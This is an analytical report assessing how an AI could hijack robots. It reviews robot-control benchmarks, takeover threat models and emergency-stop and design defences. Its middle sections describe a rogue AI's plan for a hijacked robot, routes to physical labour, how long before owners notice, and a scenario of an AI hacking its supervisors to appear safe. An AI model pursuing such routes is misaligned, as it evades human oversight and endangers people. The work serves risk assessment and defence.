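In *Robot-Use Agents*, MIT computer scientist Isola (2026) argues that general models could change robotics quickly because they run in the cloud and don't have to be built into each machine. They could use any robot with an internet connection, without new sensors or computers. He adds that the link between model and robot could also be open to hackers. He concedes that general models are slow and still perform far worse than control systems made for a particular robot. The experiments also suggest that the robot's cameras and hands matter more than his argument implies.

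### Experiments with handling objects

The best results for a general model date from November 2026. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a control system around GPT-6 Astra and tested it on 120 simulated tabletop tasks, using one arm with a two-finger gripper. The system succeeded in 83.3 percent of attempts, compared with 28.0 percent for π0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence. Neither model had been trained on these tasks, although the team had tuned its control system on 20 of them. On a real arm, Astra's system succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts. It stacked blocks and packed fruit every time, but succeeded in only three of five attempts at arranging flowers and two of five at washing dishes, where it had trouble locating a small tap switch.

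Astra was better at deciding where the hand should go than at moving the joints. In an early version of the system, its success rate fell from 43 to 20 percent when it had to work out the joint angles without inverse kinematics.

The cameras made an even larger difference. Removing the wrist camera cut success from 65 to 30 percent, while increasing the picture size from 224 by 126 pixels to 640 by 360 raised success from 65 to 83 percent. A hijacker has to use the cameras the robot carries and the picture quality the connection allows. The G1's camera is in its head, so results from a well-equipped laboratory arm probably overstate what an AI could do with a hijacked G1.

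A second comparison ranks general models below trained ones. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four general models on the same simulated robots and tasks in October. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95 to 99 percent on following instructions, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 86 percent. On general manipulation, which included pouring, scooping and work with two arms, all four scored 39 to 47 percent, while the leading trained models scored 63 to 66 percent. These scores include partial credit for completed steps, so they are not success rates.

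The two results may be compatible. Wu and colleagues tested every model without task-specific training, whereas the trained models in the October comparison may already have practiced similar tasks. If so, a trained model has the advantage on jobs someone has prepared it for, but a hijacker who wants something unusual would do better with a general model.

Huang and colleagues' results show that a hijacker could expect an AI to do much better at some tasks than others. The four models scored between 68 and 86 percent on opening a door, but zero on stacking bowls, because they kept failing to grip the rim. Astra also failed to stack bowls with humanlike hands that had 20 finger joints each, even after the team gave it the position of every finger and palm. A simple gripper is currently more useful to a general model than hands like these.

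*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) studied general models on 12 manipulation benchmarks and found a similar pattern. The models could often recover after a failed attempt, but poor grasping and alignment held them back.

Earlier models did far worse. In results from July 2026, Berman and colleagues had general models steer the hand of a simulated arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5 percent of the tasks. On ten of them, its success rose from 6 to 32 percent when it could place a marker on the picture and read the distance to that point. Wu and colleagues used different tasks, so the rise to 83 percent isn't an exact measure of progress, but both studies found that locating things in space was a large part of the difficulty.

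Earlier, general models needed even more help. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes tests in which models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs to control robots. The models failed without ready-made functions, though automated debugging and repeated attempts recovered much of the lost performance. Newer models probably perform better.

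A general model can also supervise a VLA by accepting or correcting the movements it proposes. In Wu and colleagues' 20 tuning tasks, this raised success from 90 to 97 percent. Berman and colleagues earlier found that older models supervising a VLA all did worse on familiar tasks than the VLA did alone, but Mythos Preview completed a significant share of three new tasks that the VLA could not do at all. They conclude that testing a general model in isolation understates what it can do with a trained controller. An AI that hijacks a robot may find such a controller already installed.

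### Experiments with finding the way

Berman and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models could steer a simulated robot dog. A ready-made walking program moved the robot's legs, while the models sent it speed commands. Across eleven tasks, including mazes and searches, Mythos Preview scored highest, with 54 out of 100. The models could reach a visible goal but lost track of where they were. A compass helped them more than most extra camera views did.

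The team then tried a real Go2. One task was to turn around, find a table marked with a blue X about 25 feet (8 metres) away, and walk up to it. Older models often missed the table while reporting that they were getting closer. No model completed a loop of the office corridors. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a small rubbish bin in the robot's path, judged it to be out of the way, and walked the robot into it. The robot caught a leg in the bin and dragged it a couple of metres.

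Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* found a similar weakness in a drone test in mid-2026. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems on practical tasks, divided the job of finding and following a person through an office into five parts. It compared 15 models with programs that its staff had written with the help of coding agents. Claude Fable 5's best runs matched or beat those programs on four parts, and its average performance did so on three. When flying a real drone, it followed a person better than the staff's program did, but it could not get from room to room by itself. In one attempt, it mistook a wall for a doorway and flew into it.

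Some hijacked robots, such as a BellaBot, would avoid this problem because they already have a map. An AI controlling a Go2 or G1 might have to build its own map from the camera and laser scanner, and Fable 5 failed that part of the drone test.

Connecting to an unfamiliar robot is no longer a serious obstacle for an AI. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a laptop plugged into a robot dog. It finished four tasks, including reading the camera and laser scanner, in an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The same tasks had taken 181 minutes for a team of Anthropic staff with Claude's help and 361 minutes for a team without it. A researcher approved the model's commands but gave no technical help. Opus 4.7 still could not write a program that brought a beach ball back to the start, because it controlled the robot's pushes too poorly.

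The human times came from the first round of the experiment, in August 2025. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) divided eight researchers with no robotics expertise into two teams. One team had help from Claude Opus 4.1, which could not connect to the robot by itself. The second round superseded that result within a year.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could plan a household robot's work when a separate system controlled its movements. People still did better than the models in October 2025, but that result may also be out of date, because the same team at Andon Labs has since reported the much stronger drone results.

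### Delay, computing power and the robot's body

General models are slow at controlling robots. With Astra in control, Huang and colleagues' simulated robots took an average of 32.5 minutes for ten simple tasks, such as picking up a block of the right colour. The delay is tolerable when nothing else is moving, because an arm can hold still between decisions, but it rules out catching a falling cup and makes nudging a rolling ball very hard. Wu and colleagues tried to save time by having Astra plan each movement while the arm was still carrying out the previous one, but the success rate fell from 58 to 52 percent.

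A general model would be too slow to balance a legged robot by controlling its joints directly. Berman and colleagues estimate that such control needs about 83 decisions a second, while general models make one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Even when the team paused the simulation to remove the delay, no model got a G1 to stand up from the floor. An AI that hijacks a humanoid therefore has good reason to leave the robot's built-in walking program running.

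VLAs can be much faster, and some need little computing power. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes one that makes 32 predictions a second on a single consumer graphics card, using less than a gigabyte of the card's memory. The model succeeded in 1,952 of 2,000 simulated trials of tasks like those it had trained on. A robot's own computer would run it more slowly but should have enough memory for it. A hijacker with root access might therefore install such a model on the robot and no longer depend on a fast connection.

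The largest VLAs would have to stay on a server because of their size. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. At the usual two bytes each, they would take about 1,100 gigabytes. The robot would send pictures to the server and receive a short series of movements, so a brief delay would only cause a pause between movements.

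The harder requirement is fitting a VLA to the robot's body. Arms differ in length and joints, and cameras sit in different places. For *ALAM* (2026), people recorded 50 teleoperated demonstrations of each of four tasks to adapt a model to one small arm. An AI could not collect these unnoticed on a stranger's robot. It could pay somebody to record them on a robot of the same model, then use the adapted VLA on every robot of that model it hijacked. Like a fleet-wide credential, the training would be reusable, although homes and offices vary more than software does.

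A general model needs a robot's measurements, though not demonstrations. Huang and colleagues' system put away chess pieces with four different robots because the team had given it each one's dimensions and joint layout. When they withheld the gripper's dimensions and advice on how to make contact, success fell from nine tasks in ten to seven in ten, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 68 minutes. A hijacker could often get these measurements from the maker's developer documentation, but a robot with a home-made gripper would be harder to exploit because that documentation wouldn't cover it.

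### Fetching and plugging in a cable

Suppose an AI has hijacked a two-armed robot in an office, either a humanoid such as a G1 with grippers or a wheeled machine. The AI's goal is to have the robot fetch a network cable from a shelf in the next room and plug it into a computer.

| Step | Who or what supplies the skill | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the cameras and controls | The AI, by writing a program | The maker has encrypted or hidden the interface |
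| Find the shelf | A general model, or the robot's own map | The model loses track of the robot's position |
| Walk or drive there | The robot's built-in controller | A closed door, or an obstacle that the model misjudges |
| Pick up the cable | A general model or a VLA | No fingers, no camera near the hand, or a tangled cable |
| Carry it to the computer | The built-in controller, while the gripper stays closed | The cable catches on furniture or slips |
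| Line up the plug and push it in | A VLA trained on this kind of robot | The plug is a few millimetres off |
| Check that it worked | A general model | The model wrongly concludes that it has finished |

The wheeled robot has an advantage in the middle steps because it can't fall over, and a restaurant or delivery model may already have a map of the building. A humanoid can use stairs and step over a cable on the floor. Current AI models can complete the first five steps with either robot when a run goes well, though the AI might need several attempts to find the right room.

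Pushing in the plug is the hardest step. Huang and colleagues had Astra try it with an Ethernet cable, and it did not line up the connector accurately enough. It also failed to put a phone on its charger, though it did fit a round block into a matching hole. Wu and colleagues' measurements help explain these failures. At its best settings, Astra's estimates of an object's position were off by 9 centimetres on average, and only 28 percent were within 5 centimetres. It can correct its aim by looking again as the hand gets closer, which is enough for picking up fruit. But an Ethernet plug has to line up within about a millimetre, and once the hand is close, the gripper may block the camera's view of the socket.

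Touch can partly replace sight. In *TacZero* (2026), general models tried to push a peg into a hole using readings from touch sensors. With a round peg, Astra succeeded in 75 percent of trials when it got the readings as numbers, compared with about half without them. Claude Fable succeeded in 2 of 10. With a rectangular peg, which must also be turned the right way, like a plug, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 trials. An insertion took Astra more than seven minutes on average, including four minutes waiting for replies from the cloud. A robot without touch sensors may be able to judge force by eye. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes a robot that spreads peanut butter by watching how far the knife presses into the bread, and says this works much better than he expected.

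Trained models do this step better. The large VLA in *ScaleVLA* controlled a real two-armed robot as it picked up a charger, passed it from one hand to the other and plugged it in. It succeeded in 9 of 10 trials in familiar settings and 8 of 15 in unfamiliar ones, and typically took 58 seconds. An adapted version of the much smaller π0.5 succeeded one time fewer in each kind of setting, so a hijacker may not need the largest model. A loose network cable would probably be harder to plug in than a charger, because the cable's weight pulls on the plug.

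Performance also depends heavily on the object. *LM-X* (2026) reports 20 trials of each of seven tasks on real robots, after training for each task. The model fitted a precision part in 80 percent of trials but inserted a battery in only 40 percent.

A stranger's office is an unfamiliar setting, so 8 in 15 is the better starting point for the cable. At that rate, at least one of three attempts would succeed 90 percent of the time if the attempts were independent. They wouldn't be, because a plug that falls behind the desk ends the job, and a model that misjudges a socket once is likely to misjudge it again.

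The AI also has to hand control to the VLA at the right time. When Wu and colleagues let Astra decide, it handed over most movements even when the VLA was unreliable, and success fell from 90 to 58 percent. In the cable task, a hijacker could avoid this problem with a fixed rule that starts the VLA once the plug is near the socket.

The last step is easier for an AI than it looks. The general model might misread a picture of a half-inserted plug, but an AI that also has access to the office network can check whether the computer has come online.

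## Comparing hijacking with hiring human operators

An AI that needs a network cable plugged in could pay a person to do it. The person would rarely fail, and the AI wouldn't have to break into anything. A hijacker therefore needs a reason to prefer a robot that succeeds about half the time. Writers on AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining lasting control over people, have discussed this choice as part of the larger question of how much a program can do in the world without a body.

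### Whether a lack of bodies limits an AI

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) estimates that whoever trained the first AI able to do any remote job could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Makers have shipped only about 54,000 humanoid robots since the start of 2025. If both figures are roughly right, there would be thousands of AI copies for every humanoid, and the number of robots would limit the AIs' physical work long before the number of copies did.

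Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, explains why dependence on human workers matters most at the end of a takeover. AI systems run on chips and power stations that people maintain. If the AIs killed everybody before they had robots to do that work, they would soon shut down too. Cotra calls AIs "self-sufficient" if they could go on making copies of themselves with no people alive, and in January 2026 thought this more likely than not within ten years. AIs would need robots to survive human extinction, but Cotra thinks they could plausibly control the world while people still did key physical jobs for them.

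In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how soon AIs could manage without people. Lee thinks it will probably take about 50 years. He argues that robot hands are far worse than human ones, and that better hands would not be enough. A robot that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days can't replace a human body that works for decades. The jobs left for people would also be spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of the work, somebody has to be at that mine. Lee thinks an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people.

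Cotra replies that control software is the main reason humanoids are not very useful today. If so, a better AI could make existing robots useful immediately. General models have rapidly improved at controlling simple arms, which supports this view. Lee's point about durability still applies, since better software can't repair a worn elbow motor.

Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety research, emphasises that an AI today can do physical harm mostly through people, and that the most dangerous actions require several people to cooperate. Any of them might refuse or warn somebody, an obstacle that a capable robot would remove.

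RAND, the American research organisation, has studied how an AI might cause human extinction. Its report lists four requirements, according to The Sociable: the goal itself, a connection to key physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. RAND's Michael Vermeer concludes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would be harder to cause than many people think. A few months later, he and several colleagues published the most detailed case that an AI could gain the physical abilities it lacks by hacking robots.

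### The argument that hacking removes the limit

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that people will put mobile, dexterous robots in homes, warehouses and factories because they are useful. If many of these robots share a flaw, a hostile state or a rogue AI could command them without having built, paid for or delivered any. The paper describes an attacker as "one software update or hack away" from acting through them. In its worst case, hijacked robots and vehicles attack a major American port and block the emergency services.

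The argument is strong on getting robots into position, because their owners have already put them close to people and equipment. It is weaker as a description of current robots. Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run an advanced AI. They acknowledge that a hacked vacuum cleaner could do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. But the computing requirement may be too strict, because a model in the cloud can also control a robot.

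In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied the same idea to Unitree, writing that in a takeover "all the Unitree robots on the planet" could be used for mass surveillance and coordinated operations (Clark, 2025). The study he was discussing covered the G1's reports to its maker, not the takeover of a fleet. Qu and colleagues' later cloud attack better supports his claim, at least for G1s that were online.

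Other writers on AI takeover give stolen robots a smaller role. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview by Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman names control of robotic equipment as one of several channels open to an AI. But he expects an AI in the early stages to favour actions that require knowledge and very little equipment. It could steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, and use the money to hire people under false pretences. Patel objects that somebody has to open the bank accounts and that banks are slow. Shulman agrees that stolen money would not build a national army, and says he meant that the money would pay for quiet early steps.

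Shulman thinks an AI could get robots without stealing any. It would hack the computers that people use to supervise it, so that it appeared safe, then wait while people built robots and put it in charge of them. Karnofsky likewise imagines AIs working with people, some of them unaware of the plan, to manufacture robots with back doors. In both scenarios, the important break-in happens in a data centre or a factory, before the robots exist.

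Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that many routes to takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. In an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines car factories being converted to make robots, perhaps with AIs coaching unskilled workers in the meantime. In these accounts, people supply the labour until there are enough new robots. Hijacking existing robots would matter most to an AI that couldn't wait, or that needed something done where it couldn't hire anyone.

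### Five ways to get the work done

An AI could hijack robots by exploiting security flaws one at a time, or by breaking into a company whose staff already operate them remotely. It could also hire human operators, buy its own robots, or misuse robots that a manufacturer chose it to run. The entries below on discovery and duration are judgements, since nobody has measured either.

| Route | Cost | Skill gained | Chance of discovery | How long it lasts | How far it scales |
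|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking robots | Very little per robot after the first | The robot's built-in functions | High for visible work, low for watching | Hours or days for visible work | Every robot with the flaw, wherever it is |
| Hijacking operators' accounts or workstations | One break-in at a company | Robots already set up for a job | Fairly high, because staff watch the robots | Until the company blocks the login | Up to 50 robots per operator in one Japanese fleet |
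| Hiring remote operators | About $2 to $55 an hour | Human judgement and hand control | Low if the job looks ordinary | As long as the AI can pay | Limited by robots, because operators don't bring their own |
| Buying or renting robots | About $25,000 each to buy, plus space and repairs | The built-in functions and whatever the AI adds | Low for a few, higher for thousands | Months or years | Limited by money and production |
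| Using access the AI already has | Nothing extra | Controls that the maker has fitted to the robot | Low until the AI misbehaves | Until the maker replaces the AI | Potentially the whole fleet |

Most published operator wages are for producing training data in a company's own building. Live in the Future lists $25 to $35 an hour at the humanoid maker Figure and $22 to $31 at its competitor 1X. OpenTrain AI's job advertisement *Robot Teleoperator* (2026) offers $30 to $55 and is labelled remote, but its requirements specify shifts at a robotics facility. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla paid people up to $48 an hour to walk around in motion-capture suits for more than seven hours a day.

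Long-distance operation can be much cheaper. Outsource Accelerator, citing the news site Rest of World, describes workers in the Philippines who look after shelf-stacking robots in Tokyo convenience stores. Each earns roughly $250 to $315 a month and manages up to 50 robots, which need help about 4 percent of the time. At 160 hours a month, the pay comes to about $1.60 to $2 an hour, or 3 to 4 cents an hour per robot for a worker managing 50. An AI that replaced these workers would save almost nothing and would still need robots.

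Operators' accounts are more valuable to an intruder than their labour, because taking over one workstation might give the intruder 50 robots with working arms, already in place and able to do most of their job without help. But the robots would be in shops full of customers, and they have only been trained to stack shelves, so the intruder would have to supply the skill for anything else. An operator whose screen showed a robot leaving its shelf would probably call a supervisor.

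An AI that hires an operator, by contrast, gets a person who can handle unfamiliar objects, but that person needs a robot in the right building. For many jobs it would be easier to hire somebody who can go there. Humanoid Guide's *Gig Workforce Emerges to Train Humanoid Robots* describes people in more than 50 countries who earn about $15 an hour filming themselves folding towels and loading dishwashers, then send the video to a distant employer.

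Lee hopes that people would refuse to live as an AI's hands, following orders through an earpiece. They might well refuse to do so for a whole society. But the filming jobs suggest that ordinary pay is enough to get people to do an ordinary-looking task, particularly if they don't know who the employer is. Some people may not require pay. Coefficient Giving reports several cases in which people came to believe an AI was sentient and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes.

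Buying robots is slower, but the AI could keep them because no owner would come looking for them. A human accomplice or a front company could make the purchase. Xpert.Digital assumes a price of $20,000 to $30,000 for a household robot that people operate remotely. At $25,000 and 2,000 working hours a year for three years, the robot would cost about $4.20 an hour before repairs, though three years is optimistic given Lee's doubts about durability. If the robot did 5 percent as much work per hour as a person, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost about $83. At 50 percent, it would cost about $8, well below most American wages.

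An AI that a maker had chosen to run its robots would not need to hijack them or hire human operators, because it would already be an authorised controller. Karnofsky expects companies to put AIs in control of large numbers of machines because it is profitable, and thinks hostile AIs would mostly behave well until they could act together. Developers have already connected general models to robot arms and robot dogs in experiments. This route is cheap and hard to detect compared with the others, and it could give the AI control of a whole fleet. But it is open only to the AI that the maker chose, and only if that AI's training has gone badly wrong.

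### How much labour a hijack would yield

The value of a hijacked fleet depends on more than its size:

*labour gained = robots held × working hours before loss × output relative to a human worker*

The result is in hours of human work. "Robots held" counts the machines that the hijacker actually controls, which may be far fewer than the number exposed. Working hours exclude charging and waiting. Output is the share of a person's hourly work that the robot completes in an hour at the same task, after allowing for failures.

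If a hijacker controlled all 673,816 Shark vacuums that gave the relevant reply and drove each for one hour, they would gain no labour for carrying boxes or plugging in cables, because the vacuums can't do either task. The vacuums can clean floors, but cleaning strangers' homes is of no use to the hijacker.

The same fleet would supply up to 673,816 hours of video if used for surveillance. Hiring people to film that much, at the $15 an hour they are paid for filming chores, would cost about $10 million. That figure exaggerates the footage's value because some models may have no camera and most living rooms would be of no interest. The useful footage would come from the few places where nobody would agree to film.

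The comparison for humanoids assumes that the hijacker controls 3,000 at once, a number between the low and high estimates of how many were exposed in September 2026. The output figures also require an assumption about working speed. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 32.5 minutes to do ten simple tasks. If a person needed ten seconds for each task, Astra worked at about 5 percent of human speed. A control model trained for the job might reach 50 percent.

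The number of working hours could be as low as one, if owners switch off their robots before the first battery runs down. The high case is 120 hours, or four hours a day for a month. The table shows the cost of this labour at $30 an hour, which is the middle of Figure's range and close to the average American factory wage of $30.19 that Live in the Future gives for May 2026. It also shows the cost at $2 an hour, the upper end of the Philippine rate.

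| Working hours per robot (assumed) | Output (assumed) | Labour gained from 3,000 robots | Cost at $30 an hour | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 150 hours | $4,500 | $300 |
| 1 | 50% | 1,500 hours | $45,000 | $3,000 |
| 120 | 5% | 18,000 hours | $540,000 | $36,000 |
| 120 | 50% | 180,000 hours | $5.4 million | $360,000 |

In the lowest case, hijacking 3,000 humanoids yields as much work as four people do in a week. In the highest case, it yields as much as about 90 people do working full-time for a year. The $2 column is the less realistic comparison because that wage doesn't cover a robot for the operator to drive.

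With the number of robots fixed, the time before loss changes the labour by a factor of 120, while output changes it by only a factor of 10. Hijacking more robots also tends to shorten the time before loss, because more owners could notice. Suppose that in every hour of work there is a 1 percent chance that a robot's owner notices something wrong and tells the maker. The first report would then arrive after about 33 hours on average with three hijacked robots, and after two minutes with 3,000.

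In both cases the hijacker gets about 100 robot-hours before the first report. At 5 percent output, that is five hours of human work, worth $150 at the American wage. Any further hours depend on how long the maker takes to respond, which has ranged from days at Pudu to months at SharkNinja. The 1 percent chance of a report is a guess, probably a low one for a humanoid that walks around among people, and a higher chance would leave the hijacker with even less.

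With today's AI, saving wages is therefore a poor reason to hijack robots. An intruder with enough money to rent the computing power for 3,000 robots could afford to hire a few people for a week. A better reason would be to do physical work in a building that no hired person could enter.

### Owners, batteries and distance

Owners will usually notice if a robot disappears, but they may not notice if it works at night and is back in place by morning. If the hijacker keeps the robot's daytime behaviour normal, the owner will also continue to charge and repair it. Once the robot leaves the building, it has only its remaining battery charge, perhaps an hour or two, and nobody to fix it if it falls.

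The need for repair is a much bigger obstacle to a long takeover than to a single job. An AI that had turned openly against people could not expect them to replace the motors in its stolen humanoids. Lee points out that if an AI needed only a thousand robots, it could cope with them breaking down every week by constantly repairing or replacing them. Somebody would still have to do those repairs, so hijacking can't make an AI self-sufficient unless the AI also captures the workshops, the parts supply and machines able to do the work.

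Hijacked robots are also scattered. Three thousand humanoids in 3,000 buildings can't assemble a server rack together, and most have no way to travel to one place. Scattering can slow the defenders too. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research laboratory for the safety of AI-controlled machines, warn that shutting down a fleet may require physical visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. The visits would be necessary if the hijacker had replaced the robots' software and cut off the maker, but if the hijacker's commands still went through the maker's cloud, the maker could block them all remotely.

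These objections may not matter for a brief task. The formula assigns the same value to every hour of work, but ten minutes in a locked server room could be worth more to an AI than a month in a shop. Coefficient Giving argues that a group of robots much smaller than an army could cause a catastrophe, for example by attacking a political leader or running a biological laboratory without people. Paying an employee to do something in a secure room could cost much more than $30, and the employee might tell someone. But the robot would have to succeed almost on the first attempt, and current models are worst at the precise handling that much laboratory or server work requires.

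A hijacked robot would also have to be in the right building. If 3,000 hijackable humanoids were spread at random over a million large workplaces, a particular workplace would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing at least one. With 300,000, the chance would be about 26 percent. Real robots are spread unevenly, with many in universities, technology companies and factories, which may interest a hijacker more than the average office does.

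Spying has the fewest obstacles, because the robot doesn't need hands and can keep behaving normally. Vermeer and colleagues would allow robot vacuum cleaners in most offices but ban them from military command centres and the Oval Office, where they think the risk of espionage and sabotage far outweighs the labour saved. An AI planning a takeover could use pictures from inside a building to learn when guards change or which door people leave open, then hire a person to do the physical work.

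Growth in the number of robots strengthens the case for hijacking mainly for brief tasks, because each new robot might give an intruder a pair of hands in another building. It does little for bulk labour if a larger stolen fleet also attracts attention sooner. A production rate of about 10,000 humanoids a year came up in Cotra's debate with Lee, and makers shipped almost four times as many in the first nine months of 2026. Lee's caution comes from watching Starship's delivery robots, which worked well on pavements six years before the debate but are still not everywhere, although the company has grown a great deal.

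## Stopping a hijacked robot and closing the ways in

A person standing beside a hijacked robot needs a way to stop it that the hijacker cannot undo. The Stop button in an app sends a message that a program on the robot has to act on. A hijacker who controls that program can ignore the message or start the motors again, as Makris says is possible on the Yarbo mower. A switch that physically disconnects the motors from the battery doesn't depend on a program, so nobody can reverse it remotely.

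### Software stops and power switches

Boston Dynamics' Spot has both. According to the company, the Stop button on Spot's tablet cuts motor power, but the command goes through software. Under the company's *E-Stop Service*, the tablet or another controlling program has to check in with the robot at set intervals, and the robot cuts motor power if a check-in is late. This works well when a tablet crashes or loses its connection, but it protects less against an intruder with permission to change the settings, who could allow up to 18 hours between check-ins. Since software release 3.3, Spot can also run without any check-ins.

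Spot's body also has a lockout button that mechanically disconnects motor power and can only be operated by hand. This is according to ManualsHive's *Boston Acoustics SPOT User Manual*, a copy of Spot's guide under the wrong company's name.

A physical emergency button doesn't always cut power. On the RBQ, a robot dog from Rainbow Robotics, the button on the rear puts all the joints into high damping, which makes them resist movement. Rainbow Robotics says a button on the control screen does the same. An assessor should find out whether software could end the damping while someone is still holding down the physical button.

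MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree G1 User Manual* describes the emergency stop as a two-button combination on the handheld controller that makes the robot sink slowly to the ground. The command travels over the radio link that Qu and colleagues hijacked, and an intruder with root access to the motion computer could replace the program that executes it. The owner can also switch the G1 off at the battery, but has to hold the button for more than two seconds on a robot that may be moving. Melonee Wise, speaking as product chief of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said the industry lacked even "that easy big red button" for stopping a robot, Tech Briefs reported.

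### What happens when a balancing robot loses power

A 50-kilogram robot dog running at 3 metres per second has about 225 joules of kinetic energy, by Sabouri's calculation, and cutting the power doesn't remove it. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) gives a response time of up to 200 milliseconds for Spot's emergency stop. With the same response time, the running robot would travel up to 60 centimetres before its motors lost power, then slide or tumble.

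On flat ground, Spot lowers its body and its arm collapses. Boston Dynamics designed the arm to go limp because a stiff one could flail or prop the robot up in an unstable position. The manual advises operators to keep 1.2 metres clear in front and behind and 2 metres clear on each side. On a slope or stairs, the robot may tip over.

Cutting power to a humanoid can make it fall, and the fall can be more dangerous than the movement being stopped. A G1 weighs about 35 kilograms and has 70 joules of kinetic energy at its top speed of 2 metres per second. A fall that lowers its centre of mass by half a metre releases about 170 joules. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an article by a company that sells safety equipment, argues that cutting power to a walking humanoid may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. This is plausible if the robot has only lost its connection beside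 a child, but much less so if a hijacker is using it to hit somebody.

People nearby therefore have to judge the immediate danger. If the robot is attacking or crushing someone, they should cut the power at once. If it is standing still or walking away, they should clear the area first. MYBOTSHOP's procedure for switching off a standing G1 requires one person to hold it upright while another works the controls, and nobody should try this with a hijacked robot.

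*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes a gentler stop, in which a trained program estimates whether the robot can come to rest without falling and switches to damping if it can't. This could prevent injuries in ordinary emergencies, but a hijacker with root access could delete the program. A maker could add a separate timer that gives the robot two seconds to kneel and then cuts the power whatever the software is doing, though a hijacker would still control the robot for those two seconds.

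ISO, the international standards body, has only a committee draft of its standard for industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a purely teleoperated humanoid.

### What the owner should do, in order

One person should **cut motor power** while everyone else stays at least two metres away. An intruder who has root access or has sent the robot a malicious update can disable stops that depend on software, but not a true power switch. If nobody can reach the switch safely, people can shut the robot in a room and wait for the battery to run down, which takes about two hours on a G1.

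**Network isolation.** If the robot has a mobile-data connection, as the Hookii mower and the Vision 60 do, the owner should remove the SIM card or modem as well as disconnecting the robot from Wi-Fi. If these parts are sealed inside, the owner should keep the robot switched off. Turning off a radio in the app may fail, because an intruder with root access can turn it back on. Blocking the robot on the owner's router may also fail, since Laflamme made a G1 join a different network. Isolation keeps out further updates from a compromised maker but doesn't remove those already installed. Other devices that shared a network with the robot also need checking.

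Before resetting anything, the owner should preserve evidence by writing down what happened and when, saving the router's logs, and asking the maker which accounts and addresses sent the robot commands. An intruder with root access can erase or falsify the robot's own logs, so records kept elsewhere are more reliable. If somebody has broken into the maker's update service, the maker's cloud records may also be unreliable.

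The way the owner cuts power also affects the evidence. Spot's computer can stay on while the lockout button disables the motors, but switching off a G1 at the battery erases anything held only in working memory. That loss is worth accepting if the robot is dangerous. Investigators could not remove Spot's drive and read it elsewhere, because its storage can be decrypted only inside that particular robot.

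**Reinstalling trusted software.** A factory reset may leave the intruder's program in place, just as it left Yarbo's own tunnel. An intruder with root access could also block an update while making it appear to succeed. A specialist should therefore wipe or replace the storage without relying on the software already on the robot. If a G1 has two computers, this needs to be done on both. The AI models need replacing too because, as Laflamme warns in Paganini's report, an intruder could have altered the ones the robot uses to interpret its surroundings.

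The new software also has to be genuine. NVD (2026), the American vulnerability database, lists a flaw that appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026. Outsiders could obtain the key material that protects Unitree's update files, so they could alter an update and the robot would still accept it. Nobody had publicly shown how to install such a file without the owner's knowledge, but an owner looking for clean software on a forum might install one willingly. If an intruder has compromised the maker, a valid signature doesn't prove that an update is genuine, because the intruder may have signed it with the maker's key. The owner then has to keep the robot offline until an independent specialist has examined the software, or stop using the robot.

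**Replacing credentials** comes last because an intruder who still controls the robot could read the new Wi-Fi password as soon as the owner enters it. The owner should change the passwords from a computer that was never connected to the robot, and ask the maker to end all existing sessions. Fox News notes that many homes use one Wi-Fi network for phones, laptops and security devices. All of these will need the new password. A separate network for the robot would limit the damage from any future hijacking.

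Owners can't change every credential. Yarbo co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann told The Verge that each robot would get its own root password, but that owners would not receive it. If a fleet-wide credential has leaked, only the maker can replace it, and if the maker's systems are compromised, the same intruder might get the new one too.

### What makers can build in

Spot's documentation describes several protections that weaker products lacked. The status lights appear in its user guide and the arm's clutches in the arm manual, while the other protections come from the security white paper by Boston Dynamics (2024):

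| Design choice | Spot, as documented | A weaker product | Cost to the maker or owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys unique to each robot | Separate Wi-Fi password and storage keys | Yarbo used one root password for the fleet | The factory and support staff have to manage a key for every robot |
| Permissions for each robot | A login token works only on the robot that issued it | A certificate from one Shark vacuum worked on others | Ownership records have to stay correct through sales, rentals and repairs |
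| Signed updates | The robot checks the signature, and an administrator installs the file | The HOBOT window cleaner accepted unsigned firmware | Owners can't install their own repairs |
| Temporary support access | Short-lived credentials, with notice, consent and a log | The Go1 had a permanent, undocumented tunnel | Help takes longer if the owner is away |
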